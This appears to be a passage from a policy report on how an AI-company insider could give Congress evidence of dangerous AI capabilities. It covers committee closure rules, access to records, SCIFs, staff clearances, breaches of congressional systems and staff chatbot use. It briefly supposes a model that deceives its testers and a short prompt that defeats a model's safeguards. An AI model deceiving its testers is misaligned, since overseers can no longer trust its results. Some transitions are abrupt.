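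By December 1970 Fulbright had nearly all the material Ellsberg possessed. His aide Norvil Jones made clear that Fulbright would not hold the public hearings he had once planned, because neither the public nor the committee had much interest in them. POV's *In Context* reports that Senator George McGovern and Representative Pete McCloskey also received copies, and that none of the three disclosed the contents. Ellsberg turned to the *New York Times* in March 1971, and the paper began publishing in June, about nineteen months after Ellsberg first approached Fulbright.

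The committee stored secret material less securely than this silence suggests. Jones kept a related secret paper in a safe, but when Ellsberg came to collect it, Jones simply handed it over. Ellsberg carried the package of about 500 pages to another senator's office.

Senator Fulbright opposed the Vietnam War and chaired a Senate committee, yet the Pentagon Papers changed nothing during the nineteen months he held them without making them public. That much silence would be an excellent result for attack code, but it would defeat the purpose of giving Congress evidence that a company is ignoring a danger.

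A committee can also fail to act through inattention. After a bomb killed 19 US airmen at the Khobar Towers complex in Saudi Arabia in June 1996, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee criticised the Defense Secretary for ignoring intelligence about the threat. The committee had received the same reports and done nothing. Snider accepted that guarding the complex wasn't the committee's job, but said it could have raised the matter with the people responsible. He added that Congress read very little of the finished intelligence it received. An engineer's memo could easily go unread too, unless someone on the committee's staff expected it and understood why it mattered.

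### Whether committees can judge an AI hazard

Critics of the committee route say Congress lacks the technical staff to tell a serious AI hazard from a false alarm. This criticism has some merit. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists to advise committees, and it now relies largely on the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service for that kind of help.

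The August letter shows that some congressional offices can at least ask good questions. The senators asked how officials distinguished isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities and from capabilities too dangerous to release, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Whoever wrote those questions could probably supervise a testing programme, though perhaps not run one. But the letter came from five senators' offices, so it is weak evidence about the staff of any particular committee.

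Supporters can also answer that oversight often requires less expertise than testing. In March 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Fulbright's committee in public that a new Soviet missile could let Moscow destroy all land-based US missiles within five years. The committee had already heard a secret intelligence estimate that suggested otherwise. Its members didn't need to understand missile guidance to see that the two accounts conflicted. They called the CIA's director to testify in closed session, and the full Senate debated the issue in secret before narrowly funding the missile defence that Laird wanted. Someone had also leaked the estimate's conclusions to the *New York Times*. A committee could likewise compare an engineer's memo with an agency's public assurances without seeing any attack code.

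Taking dangerous material to a committee works only if the committee has a second source. Before the Senate voted on the Gulf War, its intelligence committee heard almost daily briefings that predicted at least six months of fighting and many casualties. Nobody gave the committee an assessment of US forces to compare with the briefings, and few senators asked for one. Several voted against the war largely because of the briefings. The ground fighting was over in days. At least one senator who sought information elsewhere switched to supporting the war.

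A committee may struggle to find a second source on AI. If VandeHei is right that only the NSA can properly attack-test the top models, a committee investigating the NSA's decisions can't get another opinion from inside the government. It would have to ask the companies, which have a stake in the answer, or outside researchers, who would need clearances to read a classified score.

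## How committees close a session and who can read the record afterwards

Congressional committees hold their hearings in public unless they vote otherwise. If a committee wants to question the engineer about the attack code, it must first vote to hold a closed session, which congressional rules call an executive session, and send the public and press out of the room. But in most House committees any Representative may still stay and listen, and in both chambers Members who don't sit on a committee generally have a right to see its records. The two intelligence committees control access much more tightly, so the safety of a closed session depends heavily on which committee holds it.

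### Closing a House hearing

Clause 2(g) of House Rule XI, which governs committee procedure, lets a committee close a hearing if disclosing the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or a House rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), the committee must take a recorded vote in open session with a majority of its members present. A 40-member committee, for example, needs 21 members present, and 11 of those 21 can close the hearing.

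Because members could easily reveal the secret while debating whether to close the hearing, the clause lets them hold that debate in private. They need only the quorum for taking testimony, which can be as few as two members. To protect reputations, clause 2(k)(5) also lets the committee vote to hear testimony in private if a committee member or a witness asserts that it may defame, degrade or incriminate someone. This might apply to an engineer who plans to name the managers who ignored a test result.

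The national security ground depends on the harm disclosure would do, so the material doesn't have to be classified. A House committee could close a hearing on the engineer's unmarked attack code if its members judged the code dangerous enough. They would find it harder to justify closing a hearing about a model that deceives its testers, because disclosing the deception would pose no obvious danger to national security.

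Most House committees can close a hearing for one day and vote to add a second. The Appropriations, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence committees can add up to five consecutive days. The House Science Committee, which oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can add only one. Two days are probably enough for one witness, but perhaps not for an inquiry into a whole testing programme.

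Hearing notices and witness statements can also reveal what a hearing is about. The chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless the committee votes for a shorter period or the chair and the senior minority member agree that there is good cause. Committees normally post a witness's written statement online 24 hours before the hearing, and no later than a day after it. They may redact the statement to protect the witness's privacy or security. Some committees keep statements containing classified or sensitive information in their own rooms, but an engineer testifying before any other committee would be wise to leave the attack code out of the written statement.

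The House intelligence committee has looser rules for closing a hearing but stricter rules for what happens afterwards. Under the Congressional Record's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 119th Congress* (2025), it can close a hearing with just two members present, provided that one belongs to the minority party and votes on the motion, though not necessarily in favor. The committee's briefings are always closed.

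An insider will probably talk to a committee privately long before any hearing. Clause 2(g) covers hearings and business meetings, so a committee doesn't need to vote before its staff interview an engineer or its members attend a private briefing. The first conversation can therefore happen without a public notice or vote that might alert the company.

The intelligence committee also has useful protections for witnesses. It withholds a witness's name on request, although the chair can override this. Agency staff can't attend its depositions (sworn questioning outside a hearing), which matters to a contractor's employee with a complaint about the NSA. But a witness who wants a lawyer at a hearing closed for classified testimony must find one with the right clearance, and the lawyer must prove it at least 24 hours ahead. If an agency's representative attended a closed hearing, the agency's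 head may ask for the transcript, and the chair can hand it over after consulting the senior minority member.

### The Senate's trade-secrets ground

Paragraph 5(b) of Senate Rule XXVI, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, gives six grounds on which a committee may close a meeting. One is to protect national defence or confidential foreign relations. The others cover staff matters, accusations against individuals, informers and criminal investigations, trade secrets, and anything that another law or a government regulation requires the committee to keep confidential.

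A Senator must move to close the meeting and another must second the motion. The committee can then go into closed session, but only to discuss whether it needs to close, and must return to open session immediately afterwards for a recorded vote. As worded, the rule requires a majority of the committee's members to agree, so a committee of 20 needs 11 votes however many Senators attend. A single vote can cover a series of meetings on the same subject for up to 14 days.

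House Rule XI does not list trade secrets as a ground for closing a committee session. A Senate committee can close a session on that ground only if an Act of Congress requires government officers to keep the information confidential, or if the government obtained it in confidence and needs to keep it secret to prevent undue injury to the owner's competitive position. The second condition excludes information that the owner supplied when applying for a specific government benefit, financial or otherwise.

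An AI company that shared test results with the NSA under the confidentiality terms of the June 2026 order would probably meet the second condition, but probably not if it had submitted the same results in a bid for a federal contract. It is less clear whether papers from an insider would meet it. A committee is arguably part of "the Government" and can promise the insider confidentiality, but the company that owns the secrets never agreed to hand them over.

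The Senate manual's wording, "trade secrets of financial or commercial information", doesn't quite make sense. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Rule I—Meetings of the Committee* refers to the trade secrets of a given person "or financial or commercial information" about them, which covers much more of what a company would want to protect. Commerce is therefore somewhat safer for ordinary business secrets, provided that the Senate reads its own rule the same way.

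To get a House hearing closed, a company would have to persuade the committee that disclosure would endanger national security or break a law, not just that it would reveal training methods to a competitor. Model weights and attack code could meet that test, but a customer list or a sales forecast would almost certainly fail. This is a limited problem because the committee can read commercial papers without discussing them at a hearing, and the most dangerous material usually has the best case for closure in either chamber.

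The chair of the House intelligence committee may also treat documents that the committee requested or subpoenaed as closed-session material without holding a session, after consulting the senior minority member and considering how sensitive or confidential the documents are. The rule doesn't cover an unclassified report that the committee didn't request, so an engineer would do better to describe the report in general terms and let the committee request it. Section 798's exemption for codes and intercepts similarly protects only material that a committee has demanded.

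### What other Members can see

Members of Congress can usually read a committee's records without sitting on the committee. Clause 2(e)(2) of House Rule XI makes committee records the property of the House and gives every Representative access to all of them except some Ethics Committee records. Paragraph 10(a) of Senate Rule XXVI uses nearly the same words to give all Senators access to committee records.

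House Members also have a right to attend hearings, and no committee except Ethics can exclude them unless the full House votes to allow it for a particular series of hearings. Senate Rule XXVI gives other Senators no express right to attend a closed meeting, but it requires the committee to keep a complete transcript or recording of every meeting, open or closed, which Senators can consult afterwards. A majority of the committee's members can vote not to keep this record. This would be sensible when a witness has to describe an attack in detail, but it would leave the committee with no exact account of the evidence.

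If all 435 voting Representatives read the record, and each posed the hypothetical one-in-a-thousand risk used earlier, the chance that it stayed secret for a year would be about 65%. Very few would probably ask to see a technical report, but some of those who did would want it for a fight over AI regulation, and the committee that promised the engineer confidentiality would have little power to refuse them.

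The House intelligence committee does have that power over classified information. A Representative from outside the committee must ask in writing, explaining the request and why they need access. The committee then considers how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to be disclosed, whether the Member's other work gives them a reason to see it, and any other public interest at stake. It decides by recorded vote, and can refuse, provide a briefing or another substitute, or approve all or part of the request. It can also open the material to the whole House.

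If the committee approves a request, its security director logs who received what and when. The Member must sign an agreement to follow the committee's rules, and the committee keeps any notes unless it votes to let the Member store them securely elsewhere. When sharing information this way, the committee is also supposed to leave out material from special access programmes, which are secret projects with extra limits on who may know about them.

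These controls suit operational detail, but they also give the executive branch a part in deciding who sees a warning. The committee must consult the Director of National Intelligence before it votes on a request from a Member outside the committee, and if it grants access, it must notify the agency that supplied the information. If the warning concerned the Director's own office, as the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard did, the Director would learn that another Member had asked to see the evidence. The executive branch can also ask the chair to restrict what outside Members or the committee's own members see, though the chair can refuse.

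House Armed Services is much more open. Its rule on classified material, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is meant to "ensure access" for committee staff, some personal aides and any Representative who asks to review the material. The rule refers to people with "the appropriate security clearances and the need to know", but in practice only staff need clearances, so the main obstacle for a Representative is showing a need to know. A Science Committee member drafting a bill on AI testing can do that easily. Each Armed Services member may also designate one cleared personal aide and an alternate, who can attend hearings closed for national security reasons if the chair approves.

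The open approach works better for evidence that a danger exists, and the intelligence committee's approach for attack code. A warning about a military AI contract is of little use if the Members writing AI law can't read it. An insider can't choose different rules for different pages of a single file, which is a good reason to separate the pages before delivering them.

All members of the House intelligence committee, however, may see classified papers that it receives "from any source", apart from some limits on covert action notices and any restrictions the chair accepts from the executive. So a whistleblower can't count on a friendly chair to keep such papers from the other party. Members and staff may also discuss the papers with the Senate intelligence committee and with the leaders and designated staff of the Appropriations committees, and of the Armed Services committees when the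 matter concerns defence intelligence.

The Senate intelligence committee likewise controls who outside the committee sees its classified material. When it shares material with another Senator or committee, it must remind the recipient of the duty to protect that material, and its security director must record what was sent and to whom. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976, a Senator who receives information this way may disclose it only in a closed session of the Senate.

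The table compares the committees that an AI insider might approach. For House Science and the last three Senate committees, it gives the chamber-wide rules, which a committee may tighten in its own rules.

| Committee | Who may attend a closed hearing | Who may read the record | May outside Members take notes? | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House intelligence | Its members; others by permission | Its members; others by permission for classified material | If allowed, but the committee keeps the notes | The committee by vote; for executive secrets, the clause 11(g) procedure below |
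| Senate intelligence | Its members; others by permission | Its members; others by permission for classified material | The committee decides | The committee by vote; for executive secrets, the section 8 procedure below |
| House Armed Services | Any Representative; designated cleared aides with the chair's approval | Any Representative with a need to know; cleared staff | No House-wide rule | The committee by vote |
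| House Homeland Security | Any Representative | Any Representative; its own members and staff take an extra oath before seeing classified material | No House-wide rule | The committee by vote; members and staff may show testimony to officials for classification |
| House Science | Any Representative | Any Representative | No House-wide rule | The committee by vote |
| Senate Commerce | Its members; the committee decides on others | Any Senator | No Senate-wide rule | The committee |
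| Senate Judiciary | Its members; the committee decides on others | Any Senator | No Senate-wide rule | The committee |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Its members; the committee decides on others | Any Senator | No Senate-wide rule | The committee |

Anyone with a right to read the record must still meet the other requirements for classified information, such as the House secrecy oath and clearances for staff. Storage rules may also require a Member to read the file in a secure room.

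### Releasing closed testimony

Under clause 2(k)(7) of House Rule XI, nobody may release testimony from a closed session, or use it in a public one, unless the committee authorises it with a majority of its members present. The House intelligence committee gave such authorisation in March 2026, when it voted to release the Ukraine testimony.

The House Homeland Security Committee has an exception that lets its members and staff share testimony from closed sessions with government officials, so that the officials can decide whether to classify it. This is reasonable if a witness may have revealed details of a secret programme. But if an AI engineer chose the committee because they distrusted an agency, their testimony could be passed to that same agency. The agency would then learn what the engineer had said, even if it had no power to classify the material.

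The House intelligence committee goes further than the general House rule. Its members and staff may not discuss anything they receive in closed session, "whether classified or not", even after they leave the committee. This is the clearest protection in either chamber for hazardous unclassified information, provided the committee has formally received it as closed-session material. But the committee's procedure for requests from outside Members applies specifically to classified information.

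Senate Rule XXVI has no equivalent to the House's release vote, so the Senate relies on each committee's own rules and on a general duty of secrecy. Paragraph 5 of Senate Rule XXIX forbids Senators, officers and employees to disclose the Senate's secret or confidential business, including that of its committees. Senators who break this rule can be expelled, and officers and employees can be dismissed. The rule covers unclassified papers too, but it doesn't define which papers are confidential, so a company or insider needs the committee to make clear which ones are when it receives them.

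Neither chamber lets a company or an insider veto release. A committee that promises to protect a report can later vote to publish it, and a new majority may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. The company can ask a chair for assurances, but the chair can't guarantee how the committee will vote after the next election.

### Publishing a secret over the President's objection

The intelligence committees can start a formal process to publish classified information even if the President wants it kept secret. The Senate's version is in section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, and the House's is in clause 11(g) of House Rule X.

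The Senate intelligence committee may disclose information only after voting that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee notifies the Senate's party leaders and then the President. The committee may publish after five days unless the President personally objects in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The two party leaders together, or a majority of the committee, can then take the dispute to the full Senate. Senators debate it in closed session and vote in public, without revealing the information. They may approve publication of all or part of the information, reject publication, or return the decision to the committee.

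The House process is similar. The committee votes on publication, the President has five days to object, and after an objection the committee can ask the full House to approve it. The House debates the request in closed session and votes in public. If the House rejects the committee's recommendation, the matter goes back to the committee.

In early 2018, the House intelligence committee used the first part of this process on a memo about surveillance. The four-page memo, which Republican staff had written for the chairman, Devin Nunes, alleged that the FBI and the Justice Department had abused their powers in obtaining a warrant to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The committee let every Representative read the memo, then voted along party lines on 29 January to publish it. The FBI publicly objected that the memo omitted important facts, but President Trump didn't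 object to its publication. His counsel told the committee on 2 February that he had declassified the memo, and it came out the same day.

The case is therefore a poor test of whether Congress can publish a secret against a president's wishes, because the President favoured publication. The agency that held the secret opposed it, but only the President's objection counted. The committee's Democrats wrote a reply, and the committee voted unanimously on 5 February to publish that also. Trump refused to declassify the reply as written, and the committee published a redacted version on 24 February. Neither dispute reached a vote of the full House.

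The memo also shows that a committee majority can use these rules to choose which secrets the public sees, at least when the President agrees. A majority could do the same to an AI company by publishing test results that embarrassed it and leaving out those that explained them. The memo contained facts about an investigation, and readers could argue about what it omitted, but a working attack on a control system would be dangerous to publish however fairly the committee presented it.

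The process also leaves a large gap for AI material because it restrains only the release of classified information that the executive branch supplied and wants kept secret. If a committee obtained the engineer's report directly from the company, the President would have no five-day period in which to object, and the committee could release closed testimony about it by an ordinary vote. The most elaborate safeguards in either chamber don't apply to a private company's attack code, even though publishing it could do more harm than publishing many classified documents.

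The House intelligence committee can also alert the rest of the House without telling the public. If one of its members asks it to bring a matter to the House's attention, the committee must meet to consider the request. It may then vote to seek an immediate closed session of the House, with time divided equally between the parties. This would suit a warning that Congress needs to act on without alerting attackers, as long as the speakers left out operational detail.

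### How long the records stay sealed

Committees send their old records to the National Archives. Under House Rule VII, the public can generally read committee records after 30 years, but records of hearings closed under clause 2(g) stay sealed for 50. Senate Resolution 474 of 1980 generally opens Senate records after 20 years, or 50 for some sensitive files, such as investigative records containing personal information. Committees in either chamber can set a different period. Classified documents stay closed beyond these dates until the government declassifies them.

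Fifty years is long enough to keep most records of cyber attacks closed. The software that the engineer's model broke into in 2026, for example, will almost certainly be out of use by 2076. A transcript that explains how to grow a pathogen could still be dangerous then, because the biology won't have changed. House Rule VII lets the Clerk of the House withhold a record if releasing it would be detrimental to the public interest, but someone would have to recognise the danger in a fifty-year-old file. In the House intelligence committee, any member can ask the full committee to decide whether to withhold a record that is otherwise due for release.

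The rules may change much sooner. The House adopts its rules again at the start of each Congress, next in January 2027, and usually keeps most of the old ones. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 3 January 2025 the House readopted the previous Congress's rules with specific amendments. House committees then adopt their own rules, which can take weeks. The intelligence committee adopted its rules on 7 February 2025, and the Congressional Record printed them on 11 March. The committee can also amend or waive its rules by a vote of the full committee, with 48 hours' notice.

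The Senate's standing rules carry over from one Congress to the next, but each committee must publish its own rules by 1 March of a Congress's first year. An insider who approaches a Senate committee in January or February 2027 should therefore ask which rules are in force before handing over material whose protection depends on them.

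## Secure rooms, staff clearances and computer systems in Congress

Once a committee has an insider's papers, it must store them and find people who are allowed to read them and able to understand them. Congress has detailed rules for classified information, including approved safes, secure rooms and background checks for staff. But these rules apply only to material with a government marking, and the engineer's attack code has none. An aide may keep the code in an ordinary email inbox, and in autumn 2025 intruders got into the email of at least one congressional agency.

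### Security offices, safes and SCIFs

The Senate set up the Office of Senate Security in 1987, and the House set up the Office of House Security in 2005. Each office processes staff clearances, sets standards for storing classified papers and helps investigate suspected breaches. Before 2005, House committees and Members' offices largely made their own arrangements. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service noted that the House still had no official security manual.

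Both chambers now have a security manual, and both manuals were last revised before ChatGPT was released. The Senate's, last revised in November 2020, binds all Senate employees. The House's, last revised in October 2017, "establishes recommendations", according to the Congressional Research Service, although it also sets firm limits on clearances and storage.

A Senate office may keep Confidential and Secret papers in a safe or vault approved by the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency. Top Secret papers need closer supervision and either an approved safe or a vault built to Defense Department standards. A Senator's personal office may not store Top Secret papers, and nobody may discuss anything above Secret there.

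In the House, classified papers must stay in an approved safe or within sight of an authorised person. Offices may store Top Secret papers only in a sensitive compartmented information (SCI) facility, or SCIF, a room certified for reading, discussing and storing SCI. A SCIF has soundproofed walls, alarms and controlled entry. People leave their phones outside because a phone can record or transmit a conversation. Capitol Police technicians can search rooms for listening devices before a sensitive meeting.

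A SCIF cannot stop readers from remembering what they read, so it protects lengthy AI material better than short, memorable details. A Member is unlikely to memorise two thousand lines of attack code, but could easily remember the name of the flawed product it targets or a one-sentence prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

The rooms' security also depends on Members obeying the rules. On 23 October 2019, more than two dozen House Republicans, led by Matt Gaetz of Florida, entered a SCIF beneath the Capitol to protest that Democrats were holding the impeachment inquiry over Ukraine behind closed doors. Three committees were about to question Laura Cooper, a Defense Department official, there. Some of the Republicans sat on those committees and were entitled to attend, but others were not, and several took phones in. The protest delayed the questioning by about five hours.

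Nobody has shown that a secret leaked, and the committees published Cooper's testimony the following month. The phones were probably the most serious breach, since a foreign intelligence service that had compromised one of them could have listened to anything said in the room. The protest also suggests that the staff guarding a SCIF may not stop a large group of Members at the door. An engineer describing an attack in that room would have had to stop talking until everyone without permission had left.

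### Who may read classified papers

The separation of powers is the usual justification for letting Members read classified papers without a clearance. If the executive branch ran background checks on Members, it could decide which of them were fit to oversee it. The drawback is that nobody checks Members for the debts or foreign ties that could make an agency official lose a clearance.

The House protects classified information partly through an oath. Since 1995, every Representative, officer and employee has had to swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose "any classified information received in the course of my service", except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, and a 1993 attempt to require one in both chambers failed. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee must agree under oath to follow the Senate's rules, but the committee's Senators need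 not.

Staff face stricter requirements than the Members they work for. Besides a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, they need a security briefing before they see any classified material and a refresher every year. A House resolution introduced by Representative Pat Fallon in April 2026 would require both Members and cleared staff to complete counterintelligence training in each Congress or lose access. congress.wiki (2026) records no progress on it since he introduced it.

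Each Representative may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Member must request each clearance, and the House doesn't process requests during a retiring Member's last year. It also doesn't allow interim clearances, which would let an aide start reading before the background check is complete. A Representative who takes a seat in January 2027 could therefore have no aide able to read a classified AI report for months.

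Senators also get two cleared aides, plus one fellow or official on loan from the executive branch who already has a clearance, and one cleared computer administrator. They get a third cleared aide if they serve on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the Appropriations subcommittees for defence and foreign operations. A Senator on one of these panels can therefore have five cleared people in their personal office. Senators can also ask either party's Senate leader to waive the limits. The Congressional Research Service lists no Senate equivalent of the House ban on SCI for aides.

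The list of committees with an extra place reflects where Congress has traditionally handled secrets. It leaves out Senate Commerce and Senate Judiciary, although both work on AI legislation. A pending House proposal, H.Res. 46, would stop counting some military personnel towards the limit on cleared aides, but it too would apply only to committees and subcommittees that deal with subjects such as defence, intelligence and homeland security.

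Committees are not subject to the limit of two cleared staff, but their chairs decide which staff positions need clearances, and in the House the chair must make each request. Because chairs normally belong to the majority party, the minority's technical adviser may need help from a chair of the other party to get cleared. Both chambers also count anyone who works for both a committee and a Member as personal staff, so a House committee that shares its only AI specialist with a Member's office can't use that person to read SCI.

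### A classified AI report reaches a Representative

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model and finds that it broke into an industrial control system in 12 of 40 attempts. The agency classifies the result and makes its report available to a Representative on the House Science Committee who is drafting a bill on AI testing. The Representative has sworn the oath and has an official reason to read the report. The report's marking determines who else in the Representative's personal office can read it and where the office can keep it.

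| Marking | Who in the personal office may read it | Where the office may store it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The Representative and up to two aides cleared for Secret | An approved safe |
| Top Secret, without SCI | The Representative and up to two aides cleared for Top Secret | A SCIF |
| Top Secret, with SCI | The Representative | A SCIF |
| None | Anyone the Representative chooses | No security-manual restriction |

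A Representative may employ 18 permanent aides, but at most two of them can be cleared, and the aide who knows most about AI may not be one of the two. If a report contains sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the Representative has to read it in a secure room (a SCIF) without anyone from the personal office, even a cleared aide.

The Representative may also find it hard to judge what the result means. Twelve successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 30%, but an attacker who could try five times, with an independent 30% chance of success each time, would have about an 83% chance of breaking in at least once. The Representative would also need to know whether the testers gave the model hints, and whether a real control system would lock the model out after the first failure.

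The NSA could send someone to answer these questions, but that person would be explaining and defending the agency's own test. Science Committee staff could offer a second opinion if the chair had obtained the right clearances for them. Some staff at the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service also hold clearances.

The chambers' rules also cover documents containing classified information that are written by congressional staff. If the 30% figure is classified and the Representative quotes it in a memo, the uncleared aide drafting the bill can't read the memo. The Representative could tell the aide that the bill should require repeated tests without explaining why, but the aide would then have to draft a technical rule without knowing what problem it was meant to solve.

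These restrictions keep the number of readers small, but they also make a Member likely to depend on the agency that wrote the report. That is a serious problem if the Member is supposed to check that agency's work. An unclassified summary would help more than an extra clearance because the whole office could use it.

### Dangerous papers without a marking

The engineer's unclassified test report falls outside this system. The House manual applies to information classified under executive orders or the Atomic Energy Act. The Senate manual defines classified information as official information that requires protection under a statute or executive order in the interests of national security. A private company's attack code normally meets neither description, however dangerous it is.

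The House oath doesn't cover the code either, since it mentions only classified information. An aide with no clearance may read it, and an intern may print it. If the engineer emails the report to one aide, who forwards it to the Member, the chief of staff and two committee colleagues, five people have copies in their inboxes, and some probably have them on their phones too. None of them has broken a rule in the security manuals, and the engineer has no reliable way to get the copies back.

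The House manual warns that unclassified material with government labels such as "For Official Use Only" may be unsuitable for public release or for sending over unencrypted lines. A company's "confidential" stamp isn't one of these labels. The House intelligence committee's secrecy rule does cover unclassified closed-session material, but it is a promise not to discuss the material and doesn't protect files from hackers.

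The House manual lets offices add their own security practices, and the Office of Senate Security's responsibilities cover "other sensitive information" as well as classified papers. A committee could keep the engineer's appendix on paper in an approved safe, log each reader and ban copies. This would cost very little, but the committee's staff would have to recognise the danger before the file arrived by email.

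### Break-ins to congressional systems

The case against ordinary email rests on several recent intrusions. The best documented is the breach of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. The office confirmed in November 2025 that hackers had got into its systems. Axios' *Congressional Budget Office investigating hack of its systems* (2025) cited a Washington Post report that officials suspected a foreign attacker. In 2026 the office's director, Swagel, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of the office's emails, but he did not say who.

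Swagel expected the office to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in the 2026 fiscal year, nearly a tenth of its funding, and to shrink by about six positions to cover the extra costs. Its network holds private exchanges with lawmakers and their staff, including some about national security legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025). A committee that wants to require tests of AI models may well have to explain to the office what the tests involve, which can put sensitive details in a second email system even if nobody leaks them.

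The evidence is weaker for the suspected Chinese intrusion into House committee email. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had accessed email systems used by staff of the China, foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services committees. The report said the intrusions were discovered in December, according to a summary in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers accessed email of U.S. congressional committee staff* (Nusca, 2026). It wasn't clear whether the hackers had read any messages.

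The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. Reuters' *China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports* (2026) said that Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman who called it "unfounded speculation and accusations". Jennifer Hemingway, the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who runs its security and computer services, later gave the story some general support. She told senators in April that attackers had successfully targeted "some Legislative Branch organizations" over the past year (*Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, 2026). But she didn't name the organizations, and the Budget Office breach alone could account for much of what she said.

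In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted two Chinese hacking tools, one that infected devices such as home routers and another that used them to disguise where attacks came from. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reports that investigators linked the tools to an attack on the Senate earlier in the year, but that the department's affidavit didn't identify any senators or committees. It is also unclear how far the attackers got. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the department as listing the Senate among the hacking group's "targets", while TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* reports that the department listed the Senate among victims of "computer intrusion". The same list included the Energy and Justice departments, so sending material to an agency isn't necessarily safer than sending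 it to Congress.

None of these accounts mentions a theft from Congress's classified systems. That may be because the rules for classified papers protect them, but a successful theft might also have been kept secret. The confirmed breach of the Budget Office's email is the evidence most relevant to the engineer's report, because unmarked files are sent by email. A foreign government would also have an obvious reason to search a congressional server for working attack code.

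An encrypted messaging app would reduce this risk without removing it. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told Politico in June 2026 that operatives linked to the Russian government had compromised his Signal account several months earlier, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker's encrypted messaging account hacked by Russia* (2026). Encryption protects messages in transit but can't keep them from someone who has taken over the recipient's account.

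Foreign agents also approach staff directly. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) reproduces a New York Times account of a man calling himself Chris Chen offering one of the committee's aides $10,000 or more for information about its work. The aide reported the offer, and the committee concluded that Chen probably worked for Chinese intelligence. The case is reassuring only about this aide, because one who had taken the money would have been much less likely to be discovered.

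In 2025 the same committee disclosed that someone posing as its chairman, John Moolenaar, had emailed government agencies and other institutions to ask about possible sanctions on China. Investigators linked the emails to hackers with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. An AI engineer who gets an unexpected email from a committee chairman asking for a test report should call the committee on a published number before replying.

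Stewart (2026) told a House subcommittee that House staff must take cybersecurity training every year. This training may help them recognise fake emails, but it probably won't teach them which parts of an AI test report are dangerous.

### Chatbots in congressional offices

An aide who receives a long technical report might have a chatbot summarise it, and both chambers allow staff to use chatbots for official work. Hemingway said that the Senate had approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with Senate data. Her office offers every Senate user Copilot and either Gemini or ChatGPT, at no cost to the user's office. The Senate also has an AI policy and a board to oversee the tools. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that Hemingway's aides did not immediately say whether they had given committees more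 specific guidance.

House staff may use the same three products and Anthropic's Claude. The Spokesman-Review, citing the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising Congress, reports that a House policy adopted in September 2024 generally limits AI to internal work that doesn't involve sensitive information or major decisions. On a sensible reading, the policy would bar a House aide from pasting the engineer's attack code into any of these products, but the aide would have to realise that an unmarked file was sensitive.

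In practice, staff may use AI more loosely than the rules allow. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Congress as adopting AI "quickly, broadly and with little oversight". It quoted Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, as saying that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The newspaper doesn't list Grok among the approved tools for either chamber.

The rules are clearer for classified papers, because Senate policy forbids staff to send classified information over personal computer systems. Material from AI companies' own employees poses a greater risk. For example, if an OpenAI engineer gives a Senator's office an unclassified internal report and an aide uploads it to ChatGPT for a summary, the aide has sent the evidence back to the company the engineer is complaining about.

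Business contracts usually bar an AI provider from training its models on a customer's files, and may also restrict which of the provider's employees can read them. But providers often run automatic checks for misuse, and attack code or instructions for growing a pathogen could easily trigger these checks. Depending on the contract, a flagged file might reach a human reviewer, who could recognise the report and work out who had access to it.

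Hemingway said that during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Senate planned to evaluate AI models that run on its own premises. She also asked for money to hire a data scientist to lead the work. An on-site model would keep the engineer's report away from the AI companies but would still leave a copy on the Senate's network. An office that needs only the evidence of danger should therefore remove the attack code before giving the report to any chatbot.

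## Classified leaks traced to Congress

Secrets also get out of Congress when someone entitled to have them gives them to a reporter. A leak here means a disclosure to outsiders that no rule or vote authorised, and excludes theft by hackers. Seven of the best-known cases date from 1974 to 2018, and the evidence for them varies widely. Some of the people involved admitted what they had done. In one case investigators traced the leak to Congress but not to a person, and in others nobody established whether the accusation was true. One Representative took most of the blame for a Senate aide's leak to the press.

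### Covert action and misconduct abroad

In April 1974, CIA director William Colby told a House Armed Services subcommittee in a closed session about the agency's operations against Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, who had died in a military coup the year before. Representative Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat who was not on the subcommittee, got permission to read the 48-page transcript and did so twice in June. He concluded that it contradicted what officials had told Congress.

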